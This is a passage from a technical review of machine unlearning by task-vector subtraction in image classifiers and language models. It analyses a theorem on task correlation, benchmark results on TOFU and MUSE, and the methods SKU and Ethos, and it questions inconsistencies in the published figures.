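| 0 (irrelevant) | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| −0.5 (contradictory) | 1.5 | 75% | 0 |

With contradictory tasks, subtraction strengthens the retained answer, which does not increase the hinge loss, but it also lowers the attention score. Once λ is on the order of 1/α², attention no longer picks out the tokens that matter, and the model fails at task 1 as well. This failure is the reason for the upper limit in the theorem.

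With aligned tasks, the drop in retained output grows roughly as λα. The output on the unwanted task starts at about α, because training on task 1 alone has taught the model part of task 2, and falls by about λ. If α = 0.9, the developer needs λ = 0.4 to bring the unwanted output down from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the retained output from 1 to 0.64. A smaller λ leaves the unwanted task almost intact, and a larger one lowers both outputs further. At α = 0.1, the same reduction of 0.4 would lower the retained output by only 0.04.

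The theorem subtracts τ₂ from θ + τ₁, a model that never learned task 2. For irrelevant tasks, λ = 0 therefore counts as successful unlearning. A real removal request concerns a model that has learned both tasks. In that case, the theorem's starting point, θ + τ₁, would count as the retrained model.

For strongly aligned tasks, the retrained model would still do well on task 2, since it learned most of what it needs from task 1. This is success by the usual standard, but Li and colleagues require the model to do badly on task 2. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy work often tries to imitate a retrained model, whereas a developer removing offensive content or social biases may want performance on it to be as low as possible. The impossibility for aligned tasks is a problem mainly for the second aim. Someone handling a privacy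 request who kept raising λ until the model failed would be over-forgetting.

### Coloured digits

To test the theorem, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green, so that colour gave a second clue. In the retained task, 95 percent of odd digits were red and 95 percent of even digits were green. They made three versions of the unwanted task:

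- In the irrelevant version, colour was random.
- In the aligned version, 90 percent of odd digits were red and 90 percent of even digits were green.
- In the contradictory version, only 5 percent of odd digits were red and only 5 percent of even digits were green.

The subtraction strength was chosen by testing values in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, and taking the one with the widest gap between accuracy on the retained task and accuracy on the unwanted one.

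| Unwanted task | Estimated α | Best λ | Accuracy on retained task | Accuracy on unwanted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.164 | 0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | 1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% |

The results match the theorem's prediction. For the aligned task, the best choice was not to subtract, and accuracy on the two tasks rose and fell together as λ changed.

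However, subtraction probably contributed little to these results. Someone who ignored the shapes and called every red digit odd would score 95 percent on the retained task and 50, 90 and 5 percent on the three unwanted ones. All six accuracies in the table are within a percentage point of those figures, so the edited models seem to have classified digits almost entirely by colour.

In the aligned row, λ was 0, so the results show the model's behaviour before any subtraction. The two accuracies in that row imply that the model got about 99.9 percent of digits right when they had the expected colour and about 6 percent when they had the other one. Such a model would score about 53 percent on the irrelevant task and 11 percent on the contradictory one. On this estimate, subtraction lowered accuracy by only three points on the irrelevant task and six on the contradictory one. Li and colleagues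 report drops of 45 and 90 points, measured against a separate model fine-tuned on the unwanted task. Most of the difference arises because the edited model never learned that task.

Another experiment gives better evidence that subtracting a contradictory task can help. The target was a new version of the digit task in which 90 percent of odd digits were red. One task vector came from an aligned task (estimated α of 0.792 with the target) and another from a contradictory one (−0.637). Adding the first vector alone gave 88.10 percent accuracy on the target. Adding 1.2 times the first and subtracting 0.6 times the second gave 91.74 percent, close to the 92.21 percent from fine-tuning on the target itself. Part of the gain may come from adding a larger multiple of the first vector.

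### Estimating the correlation in a real model

Nobody knows the patterns μ₁ and μ₂ for a real task, so Li and colleagues estimate α from what the fine-tuned models do. They run both models on the same test inputs and subtract each model's average output, which leaves what is particular to each input. Then they take the cosine between the two models' outputs for every input and average the results. They do this on both tasks' test sets and average again:

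estimated α = ½ (average cosine on task 1's inputs + average cosine on task 2's inputs).

If the outputs pointed the same way for three quarters of the inputs and in opposite directions for the rest, the estimate would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The scale has no clear zero in practice, since even the "irrelevant" digit task was estimated at 0.164. Two language models fine-tuned from the same base will also predict many of the same words whatever books they were fine-tuned on, which probably raises their estimate. The estimates are safer for ranking retained tasks than for use in the formulas.

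The method also needs a model fine-tuned on each task. This is manageable for two books, but the retain set for a general language model covers all of its other knowledge.

### Three novels

The language experiment avoids the main weakness of the digit experiment because the model had learned everything before the subtraction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They separately fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book and subtracted the resulting task vector from the model trained on all three books. Cai and colleagues later used the same construction on MUSE.

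The estimated correlation with the first book was 0.498 for the second Harry Potter book and 0.239 for *Pride and Prejudice*. The table shows how far ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's text and the book, fell at λ = 1. The second and third rows give results from repeating the experiment with LoRA adapters, and the third row is for Phi-3-small, which has 7 billion weights.

| Model and vector | First Harry Potter book (removed) | Second Harry Potter book | *Pride and Prejudice* |
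|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, full vector | −37.23% | −34.71% | −15.13% |
| Phi-1.5, LoRA | −35.53% | −24.11% | −13.83% |
| Phi-3-small, LoRA | −55.61% | −42% | −20.65% |

The paper reports a 52.29 percent drop for the second book in the last row, but the scores it lists, 0.2688 before and 0.1563 after, give a drop of about 42 percent.

In all three runs, the more closely related book lost more. *Pride and Prejudice* lost about 40 percent as much as the removed book each time, while the second Harry Potter book lost 68 to 93 percent as much. The adapter therefore seems to have separated the two Harry Potter books somewhat better than the full vector did. The adapters had a rank of 32, and training one on Phi-1.5 changed only 0.35 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues prove that even a rank of 1 preserves the guarantees in their small transformer, because fine-tuning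 that model strengthens a single pattern. They expect real tasks to need a higher rank, depending on how many patterns each involves.

Whether the loss on the second book counts as damage depends on who asked for the removal. Someone who holds the rights to both books may welcome it, but a developer with a licence for the second would not.

The low scores also limit what the experiment can show about memorised text. Subtracting the full vector reduced the overlap with the first book from about 0.22 to 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Unlike the model in MUSE, Phi-1.5 was nowhere near reciting the novels, so the subtraction presumably changed its vocabulary and style more than its recall of particular sentences. The experiment also had no retrained model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss on the second book a perfect method would have avoided. It compared only two retained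 books, which differ in author, century and genre as well as in α.

### How far the theory reaches

Li and colleagues' theorem covers two yes-or-no tasks, each with one pattern, in a one-layer network. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step and has dozens of layers, each altering the features it passes to the next. The theorem's starting weights are also random numbers close to zero, so the model has no earlier knowledge to damage. Developers, however, usually worry most about damaging what a model learned in pretraining.

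The treatment of contradictory tasks is especially hard to carry over to language models. The small transformer can't do well on two contradictory tasks at once, but a language model often can, because it can use the context to determine which rule applies. For example, it can learn that "unpredictable" is praise in a review of a thriller and a complaint in a review of a car's steering. The two uses may depend on different features deeper in the network, so subtracting one won't necessarily strengthen the other.

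The theorem's criterion is also stricter than accuracy. By the approximate formulas above, the retained output keeps the right sign until λ reaches 1/α, and the unwanted output takes the wrong sign once λ passes α. Between those two values, the model would answer the retained task correctly and the other one wrongly. This range is 0.2 to 5 when α = 0.2, but only 0.89 to 1.12 when α = 0.891, and both outputs in the narrower range are so close to zero that small errors could flip their signs. This may explain why no useful value of λ was found for the aligned digits, and it suggests that mild alignment allows a wider range of λ than the theorem guarantees.

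If there were many retained tasks, each would have its own α. The loss on each aligned task grows roughly as λα, so the most closely aligned task would reach an unacceptable loss first and set the limit on λ.

### Damage concentrates on close relatives

With other unlearning methods, too, the harm to retained material depends on how close it is to the material being forgotten. None of the studies below subtracts a task vector. But in both gradient ascent and subtraction, the harm to a retained example depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the gradients of the forget examples, at least while changes to the weights are small.

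*Forgetting Has Neighbors* derives the size of the effect for linear regression, where the prediction for an input x is x·θ. Each step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f also shifts the prediction for a retained example x_q, in proportion to x_q·x_f. Compared with retraining, the retained example's expected squared error rises by

(x_q·x_f)² × c × σ²,

plus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here σ² measures the noise in the data and c is the same for every retained example. An overlap of 0.5 therefore does 25 times as much harm as an overlap of 0.1.

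Because the overlap is squared, an overlap of −0.5 does as much harm as one of 0.5, so contradictory examples get no benefit here, unlike in Li and colleagues' theorem. The results differ because hinge loss does not penalise an output that overshoots in the right direction, while squared error penalises any departure from the correct value. If the goal is for the model to behave exactly as before on retained material, the squared-error result is the better guide.

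The same study tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 by deleting half the training pictures of couches. The table compares gradient ascent with retraining.

| Pictures | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All retained pictures | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| New couches | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Deleted couches | 47.4% | 68.6% |

Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the retained pictures overall, but by 33.1 points on the retained couches. Gradient ascent left accuracy on the deleted and retained couches within two points of each other. Accuracy on the deleted couches was still above the retrained model's 47.4 percent. More gradient ascent would have brought it closer to that figure, but would probably have further lowered accuracy on the retained couches.

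This pattern did not appear when the researchers only continued training on the retained pictures. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points overall and by 4.5 on the retained couches. This method does nothing to directly lower accuracy on the deleted pictures, which was still 79 percent afterward.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They ran three unlearning methods on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights and measured the increase in perplexity. In all six combinations of method and model, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on other subjects. For Meta's Llama 3.1 under gradient ascent, it became 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 times as high, respectively. The other two methods raised perplexity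 on the forget set by only 5 to 65 percent.

Su and colleagues also gave the Llama model multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. The drop was smaller for less related material, but the last two figures are close. Gradient ascent without any protection for retained text seems to do both general and local damage, and only the local damage depends on how related the material is.

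Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, also found that the retained items closest to the forget set in the model's internal features lost the most ROUGE-L. Wybitul and colleagues likewise found that forgetting biology affected medicine, chemistry and earth science more than it affected more distant subjects. Their unlearning methods trained on biology and the more distant subjects but not on these related ones, which left them unprotected.

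In earlier work on image classifiers, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) divided the same kind of data into forget and retain sets with low, medium and high overlap in the model's features. Every method did worse when the overlap was high, and some declined much more than others.

### Choosing and protecting the neighbours

Using a broad control to choose λ can hide losses on closely related material. In the couch experiment, a model that had lost a third of its accuracy on retained couches would still have met a requirement to keep 95 percent of overall accuracy. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the retain set into an adjacent part, such as other subclasses of the same category, and a remote part, and report results for each.

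A developer may be able to identify which material is vulnerable to damage before changing the model. Su and colleagues trained simple predictors to estimate how much of the damage would spread from a forget set to an evaluation set. The most useful inputs compared the two sets, for example by similarity of meaning, vocabulary and length, rather than describing either one alone. For gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, the best predictor explained about 82 percent of the variation on subjects left out of its training, and the best one on a final held-out subject explained 71 percent. Su and colleagues trained these predictors on the results of actual unlearning runs, so a developer would need to do similar runs with task vectors before using them to choose λ.

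Training can also protect related knowledge. Xu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward the model for withholding forgotten facts and for answering retained questions. When they sampled the retained questions closest to the forgotten facts more often, the retention score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forgetting score changed by half a point or less. Plain subtraction has no step where a developer could do this, but the developer could train the model a little further on the closest material afterwards.

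Such repairs can bring back what the model had forgotten. Cheng and colleagues first made image classifiers forget a subclass, then trained them on its neighbours while holding the average loss on the forget set constant. Accuracy on the forget set still rose, because the training lowered the loss on forgotten pictures that resembled the neighbours and raised it on the others, which left the average unchanged. For example, if two forgotten pictures each start with a loss of 3, they can end at 0.1 and 5.9 with the same average, and the model will recognise the first one again. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes in the spread of losses as well as in their average.

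## What the subtraction costs language models

Subtracting a task vector can make a language model lose facts that resemble the ones it should forget, lose general knowledge and skills, or stop writing coherent text. Each kind of damage needs its own test, because a model can still write fluently about an author after losing the facts about that author, and a model that produces only nonsense will appear to have forgotten the target completely.

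### Detecting each kind of damage

Questions about the retain set show whether the model has kept nearby facts. Cai and colleagues also measure extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can reproduce the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. A model that has kept the fact but phrases it differently therefore gets a low score.

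Tests of general ability have to use material unrelated to the removal request, such as TOFU's questions on real authors and world facts, or perplexity on Wikipedia articles. MUSE measures utility only on the retain set, so a model could pass MUSE after losing its ability to do arithmetic. Only three of the nine measurements in TOFU's model utility score concern the remaining invented authors, so the score can stay fairly high when the model has lost much of what it knew about them.

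Cai and colleagues measure fluency with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is not gibberish. They apply it to answers about the forget set, so it would miss nonsense that appeared only in answers about retained material. ROUGE-L can't distinguish forgetting from breakdown, because any wrong answer to a question about the forget set scores close to zero. After gradient ascent on MUSE's news articles, a model that answered these questions with "the the the" also scored close to zero on ROUGE-L. The classifier gave that model a fluency score of 0.001.

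### Lost authors in TOFU

Cai and colleagues provide the fullest results for plain subtraction on TOFU. They used the 1-billion- and 3-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. For each, they fine-tuned the untouched base model on the forget set for 20 epochs (passes over the data) and subtracted the whole vector from the full model (λ = 1). Each entry below gives the scores before and after subtraction, with the retrained model's score in brackets.

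| Model and share of authors removed | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1% | 0.743 → 0.081 (0.069) | 0.737 → 0.358 (0.751) | 0.599 → 0.556 (0.599) |
| 1B, 5% | 0.727 → 0.049 (0.063) | 0.737 → 0.148 (0.746) | 0.599 → 0.478 (0.599) |
| 1B, 10% | 0.706 → 0.046 (0.059) | 0.737 → 0.114 (0.746) | 0.599 → 0.451 (0.591) |
| 3B, 1% | 0.920 → 0.075 (0.067) | 0.884 → 0.550 (0.888) | 0.666 → 0.656 (0.662) |
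| 3B, 5% | 0.887 → 0.053 (0.066) | 0.884 → 0.214 (0.874) | 0.666 → 0.628 (0.659) |
| 3B, 10% | 0.890 → 0.048 (0.065) | 0.884 → 0.150 (0.899) | 0.666 → 0.551 (0.650) |

Subtraction removed the target thoroughly, but it also removed much of what the models could recite about the other authors. After forgetting two of the 200 authors, the smaller model kept about half of its extraction strength on the other 198, and the larger model kept 62 percent. After forgetting 20 authors, they kept 15 and 17 percent, respectively. ROUGE-L on the retain set also fell far below the retrained model's level when the forget set was large, so the strictness of extraction strength as a measure doesn't explain all of the loss.

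The other two kinds of damage were mild. Cai and colleagues report that subtraction did well on real authors and world facts, which is why model utility fell much less than extraction strength. Subtraction also raised the average fluency score of answers about the three forget sets, from 0.871 to 0.914 in the smaller model and from 0.868 to 0.921 in the larger one. The main damage on TOFU was therefore the loss of nearby facts. A user might not notice it, since a false answer about a retained author would presumably read as smoothly as a true one.

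Forget quality, the p-value from comparing the edited model with the retrained one, fell sharply as the forget set grew. In the smaller model it was about 0.4 for 1 percent of the authors, 2 in a million for 5 percent and 3 in 10 trillion for 10 percent. Part of this drop comes from the test's sample size, which grew from 40 questions to 400, because a larger sample makes the same difference easier to detect. But the edited models also had lower extraction strength than the retrained models on the larger forget sets, a sign of over-forgetting.

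Much of the damage came from subtracting too much. Cai and colleagues also tried subtracting at half the strength on the smaller model, as a baseline for their own method.

| Authors removed | Forget set, λ = 1 | Forget set, λ = 0.5 | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, λ = 1 | Retain set, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.358 | 0.611 |
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.396 |
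| 10% | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.114 | 0.309 |

Halving λ to 0.5 more than doubled extraction strength on the retain set for the two larger requests, while extraction strength on the forget set rose by only about 0.04. For the request to forget 10 percent of the authors, forget quality improved from 3 in 10 trillion to nearly 2 in 1,000. For the 1 percent request, it fell from 0.40 to 0.035, so λ = 0.5 was too weak. The larger request probably needs a smaller λ because its forget set takes more training steps (roughly 260, compared with 40), which makes the vector longer. No single λ suits requests of different sizes. Lowering λ is also only a partial remedy, since at 0.5 the model that had forgotten 20 authors kept only 42 percent of its original extraction strength on the rest.

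### Contradictory results on MUSE

On MUSE, some researchers found that subtraction removes almost nothing, while others found almost complete removal. Lee and colleagues, who created the benchmark, call task vectors especially effective at removing memorised text, but their tests showed almost no removal. They also write that the method causes a sharp drop in utility, but utility rose by 0.6 points on news and fell by 2.2 on books, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

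Membership inference also showed no forgetting on news. MUSE's privacy score is the relative difference between the edited model's result on this test and the retrained model's. A score of 0 is ideal, and −100 percent means the passages to be forgotten always had a lower loss than unseen ones. The score was −99.8 percent before and after subtraction.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look stranger. On news, the recitation score rose from 57.89 for the original model to 77.42 after subtraction, as if the edit had improved the model's memory of the articles, while utility fell from 55.52 to 47.94. On books, recitation fell from 99.70 to 99.31 and utility from 69.13 to 62.55.

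These figures probably come from more than one experiment. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same recitation, question-answering and utility scores for subtraction, to two decimal places, but slightly different scores for the original model. Cong and colleagues also don't list task vectors among the methods they implemented. They most likely took the subtraction scores from the earlier paper and measured the original model themselves. If so, their figures are not new evidence about subtraction, and the changes should be measured from the original model's scores in *Simplicity Prevails*.

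That correction makes little difference to the rise on news, which is still 19 points, from 58.29 to 77.42. Fan and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' implementation, so the two groups should have got similar results. One possible cause is a wrong sign. Adding the vector to the full model at λ = 1, instead of subtracting it, produces the model that has trained further on the articles, which should recite them better. Utility could also fall because that model has trained on a narrow body of text. This is a guess, but anyone repeating the experiment could check it by also scoring the model that has trained further.

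*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results consistent with those of Lee and colleagues. On news, subtraction lowered the score for recitation from 58.3 to 56.3, for question answering about the forget set from 63.9 to 63.7, and for utility from 55.4 to 54.6.

Cai and colleagues name over-forgetting as the method's main fault. Their vector from the untouched base model erased knowledge of the articles meant to be retained along with those meant to be forgotten. Unlike on TOFU, the fluency score also fell, from 0.800 to 0.685, while the retrained model scored 0.845.

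The table shows the results of the three studies whose construction is clear. The news model is Llama-2 and the books model is ICLM, both with 7 billion weights. All scores are out of 100.

| Study and corpus | Starting model for the vector | Reciting forgotten text | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, news | Full model | 58.4 → 57.2 | 63.9 → 66.2 | 55.2 → 55.8 |
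| Fan and colleagues, news | Full model | 58.3 → 77.4 | 62.9 → 58.8 | 54.3 → 47.9 |
| Cai and colleagues, news | Untouched base model | 57.9 → 10.9 | 64.4 → 1.1 | 55.5 → 2.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, retrained on news | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, books | Full model | 99.8 → 99.7 | 59.4 → 52.4 | 66.9 → 64.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, books | Full model | 99.6 → 99.3 | 58.3 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 62.6 |
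| Lee and colleagues, retrained on books | – | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

### Possible reasons for the contradiction

The most obvious difference is the starting model. In the table's MUSE experiments, the vector came from training the full model further whenever subtraction failed to remove the text, and from the base model whenever it removed too much. The TOFU results fit this pattern, as does the previous section's experiment with three novels, where a vector from the base model also damaged the books to be kept. However, Cai and colleagues used a higher learning rate on MUSE, which could also explain the difference by making the vector longer.

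The TOFU results help separate the two explanations, because Cai and colleagues used the same low learning rate there as Lee and colleagues. By a rough count, they trained for about 140 steps to remove 5 percent of the fictitious authors, and Lee and colleagues trained for about 120 steps on the news articles. Subtracting the TOFU vector still removed nearly all of the target knowledge. A low learning rate and a short training run therefore don't by themselves make subtraction ineffective, which favours the starting model as the explanation. The comparison is loose, since the TOFU models were smaller and were trained on short answers instead of long articles. Cai and colleagues may also have raised the learning rate for MUSE because the lower one taught the base model too little.

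How strongly Lee and colleagues subtracted the task vector is uncertain. Their formula subtracts it once, but their appendix lists a chosen coefficient of 2⁹, or 512, for task vectors on both corpora. If they multiplied the vector by 512, the model should have broken down. With a typical optimiser, each step at their learning rate moves a weight by about 0.00001 at most, so 120 steps could move it by about 0.0012. Multiplied by 512, this becomes about 0.6, whereas most weights in such a model are no larger than a few hundredths. Even a tenth of that change would be larger than most weights. Since the edited model behaved almost exactly like the original, the published scores probably come from a much smaller coefficient.

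When a model has memorised a text almost perfectly, the task vector contains little information about that text. This could explain the recitation scores on books but not those on news. None of the three explanations fully accounts for the news results.

Sensitivity to training settings may partly explain why subtraction sometimes appears to remove too much knowledge and sometimes too little. In *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues found that the success of subtraction in models that combine images and text varies substantially with the fine-tuning configuration. If language models behave similarly, two groups could use what looks like the same method and produce different vectors, one that causes over-forgetting and another that fails to remove the target knowledge.

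### Comparison with methods that train the model to forget

Cai and colleagues tested subtraction on TOFU alongside gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), each with and without training on the retain set. The table gives averages over the three forget sets for the smaller model. The row for λ = 0.5 averages the half-strength results above.

| Method | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Model utility | Fluency |
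|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | 0.871 |
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0.894 |
| Subtraction, λ = 1 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | 0.914 |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.439 | 0.565 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.244 | 0.199 | 0.484 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.491 | 0.789 |
| NPO | 0.086 | 0.246 | 0.198 | 0.592 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.493 | 0.911 |

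At full strength, subtraction made the model forget the most, but the model also kept the least knowledge of the authors it was meant to retain. At half strength, subtraction did better on all three available measures than both methods that train on the retain set. The same full-strength trade-off appeared in the 3-billion-weight model. Subtraction left it with lower extraction strength on the retain set than NPO with retain training did (0.304 against 0.415), but slightly higher model utility (0.612 against 0.587).

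The training methods may have done badly because of their settings. Cai and colleagues ran each for ten epochs at one learning rate. Cong and colleagues tested NPO on the same 1-billion-weight model and found model utility between 0.54 and 0.57 for all three forget sets, about the same as the original model's. NPO can evidently preserve much more utility than the table shows.

In Lee and colleagues' tests on MUSE, the better training methods removed text that subtraction left in place, but they also lowered the model's utility. NPO with retain training cut recitation of the news articles to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8, and utility fell to 40.5. The score for questions about those articles fell only to 54.6, so the model still knew much of what was in them. Gradient ascent and NPO without retain training reduced every recitation, question-answering and utility score to zero.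 The benchmark's stopping rule couldn't prevent this because it checked utility only at the end of each epoch, and both models had collapsed by the end of the first.

Newer methods come closer to the retrained model. Cong and colleagues' method, EASE, leaves the original weights alone and trains two small assistant models. One learns the forget set and the retained material most similar to it, and the other learns only that similar material. When the model runs, EASE subtracts the first assistant's scores for each possible next token from the model's own and adds back the second's. On news, EASE scored 13.1 for recitation (compared with 20.2 for the retrained model), 32.3 for questions on the forget set (31.7) and 49.9 for utility (56.0). On books, it forgot too much, scoring 6.0 on questions where the retrained model scored 30.3. Both assistants also have to run alongside the model, whereas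 a model with a task vector subtracted takes no extra computation to run.

Scores from different studies are hard to combine. SimNPO, Fan and colleagues' simpler version of NPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of each answer. On the Harry Potter books, three studies obtained these results with it:

| Study | Reciting forgotten text | Questions on the forget set | Questions on the retain set |
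|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| Cong and colleagues | 22.0 | 30.1 | 60.1 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) | 0.3 | 33.6 | 60.9 |

The last study used Llama-2 instead of ICLM, but the results of the first two differ almost as much. Results for NPO with retain training also vary: on news, it reduced recitation to 1.2 in Lee and colleagues' tests but only to 49.4 in Cai and colleagues'. When one method's results differ this much between papers, comparing subtraction in one paper with a rival method in another is weak evidence of which is better.

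Subtraction also loses its speed advantage on MUSE. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, subtraction took 196 minutes on the news articles, compared with 69 for NPO and 131 for NPO with retain training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs to produce the vector but stopped plain NPO after one.

### How much of the forgotten material MUSE tests

MUSE checks only a small part of what the model should forget. To write each question, Lee and colleagues took a random 2,048-token excerpt and had GPT-4 ask about one detail in it. The answer had to be a short phrase copied exactly from the excerpt. The news forget set holds about 390 such excerpts, and each can contain dozens of facts, so even one question per excerpt would leave most facts untested. A model could also lose the phrase but keep the idea, and it would still be scored as having forgotten.

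This matters little for the extreme results. If a model reproduces randomly chosen passages almost perfectly after subtraction, it has almost certainly kept the others too. A model that answers questions about both forgotten and retained articles with strings of digits is clearly broken, whatever the remaining questions are.

The margin of error matters more when a method seems to match the retrained model. EASE came within 0.6 points of that model on questions about the news articles, but Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals for scores in that range extend more than 6 points on either side. If a model that should have forgotten everything still knows one fact in 50, a test of 100 questions would find about two of those facts on average, too few to distinguish from noise. Even one surviving fact may mean the removal failed for someone who asked a company to remove a phone number.

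## Subtracting only part of the vector

A task vector trained on unwanted text also holds ordinary language skill. A model that trains on toxic online comments learns insults, but it also gets better at slang, short sentences and the usual shape of a comment. Subtracting the whole vector weakens all of these. In the simplest picture, the vector is a sum,

τ = τ_unwanted + τ_shared,

and the developer wants to subtract only τ_unwanted. A retrained model would keep the shared part, because the retained text teaches it too.

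Nothing in the vector distinguishes the part to remove from the part to keep. NegMerge keeps the entries whose signs agree across training runs, and OrthoReg constrains the changes during fine-tuning. Both use only the forget set. Four other methods, SKU and Ethos (2024) and PerTA and Unmerge (2026), add a second body of text to represent what the model should keep.

### SKU: changing the fine-tuning

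Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, changed the fine-tuning so that the vector would gather harmful content and little else. Their method, SKU (selective knowledge negation unlearning), trains a model on three losses at once and then subtracts the whole vector:

- the ordinary loss on harmful questions and their harmful answers, as in plain subtraction
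- the loss on the same questions paired with random harmful answers to other questions
- a measure of how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions differ from the original model's.

Ordinary fine-tuning ties each harmful answer to its own question. The random pairs are meant to teach the model to give harmful answers regardless of the question, which should produce a vector that covers harmful content more broadly.

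Liu and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. GPT-4 judged whether the edited model's answers were harmful, including answers that ignored the question but gave advice on another harmful subject. The table shows the results for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. The last column uses BLEURT, a similarity score, to compare answers to ordinary questions with the original model's.

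| Model | Harmful answers, questions used in training | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity, ordinary questions | Similarity to original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Plain subtraction | 35% | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| SKU without random pairs | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 | −1.15 |
| SKU without the ordinary questions | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 | −1.29 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |
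| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.12 |

After plain fine-tuning and subtraction, more than a third of one model's answers were still harmful, as were 29.5 and 37 percent of the other two models' answers. SKU reduced the rate to 3 percent for all three. Most of that reduction came from the random pairs, since the rate was 28.5 percent without them.

It is less clear why the random pairs help. They add several more harmful answers per question, which may simply make the vector longer. Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal length or with a larger λ for the plain vector. If a larger λ would have worked as well, the content of the vector matters less than they suggest.

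The reasoning behind the third loss is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues say it pushes the fine-tuned model away from the original on ordinary questions, so that subtraction will reverse the damage. But subtraction has roughly the opposite effect to fine-tuning, so an answer whose score rose by 0.3 in fine-tuning would end up about 0.3 below its original score after subtraction, which is no closer. Subtraction preserves ordinary answers only if fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. The paper's formulas would encourage this, because they maximise the negative of the divergence, which keeps the two models close. That contradicts the text, so at least one of the two descriptions of the experiment is wrong.

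The similarity scores are another reason for caution, because they show a change that perplexity would not reveal. SKU's answers to ordinary questions are fluent, but their score of −1.21 is closer to that of the model that gradient ascent wrecked than to the original model's.

SKU needs only harmful examples and some ordinary questions, and the harmful examples don't have to come from the model's training data, so the method suits removing a behaviour. Liu and colleagues leave privacy requests to future work. Random pairing seems unlikely to help with those, since someone who wants a phone number removed can supply only that number.

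### Ethos: filtering by direction

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, fine-tune in the ordinary way and then filter the vector. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of components:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction v in the layer's input and produces output in one direction u, with strength s. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. If U and V are the matrices that hold these directions, the change ΔW from fine-tuning becomes

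S = UᵀΔWV

in the same coordinates. Ethos sets every entry of S to zero if it is smaller than 3 percent of the largest one, then converts the result back into weights and subtracts it.

Suppose the original matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its two components lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Fine-tuning adds a matrix with rows (0.255, 0.245) and (0.245, 0.255). All four weights change by about the same amount, so there is no reason to drop any of them based on size alone. Along the components, however, the change is 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0.01 for (1, −1). With a threshold of 0.015, Ethos drops the smaller one, which leaves a filtered change of 0.25 in every position.

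The filter depends on a conjecture. The original model already has plenty of general skill, so fine-tuning should change the components for that skill only a little, and the large changes should belong to the unwanted material. This fails when the unwanted text also teaches something ordinary that the model lacked, such as a new format. Gao and colleagues therefore fine-tune a second copy of the model on clean text of the same kind and add that vector first:

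θ_new = θ + τ_clean − λτ_filtered.

They also take the components from θ + τ_clean instead of θ. For toxicity, the clean text was about 23,000 comments with a toxicity score of zero, equal to the number of toxic comments.

The table gives the results for OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, at λ = 0.6.

| Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 12.5 |
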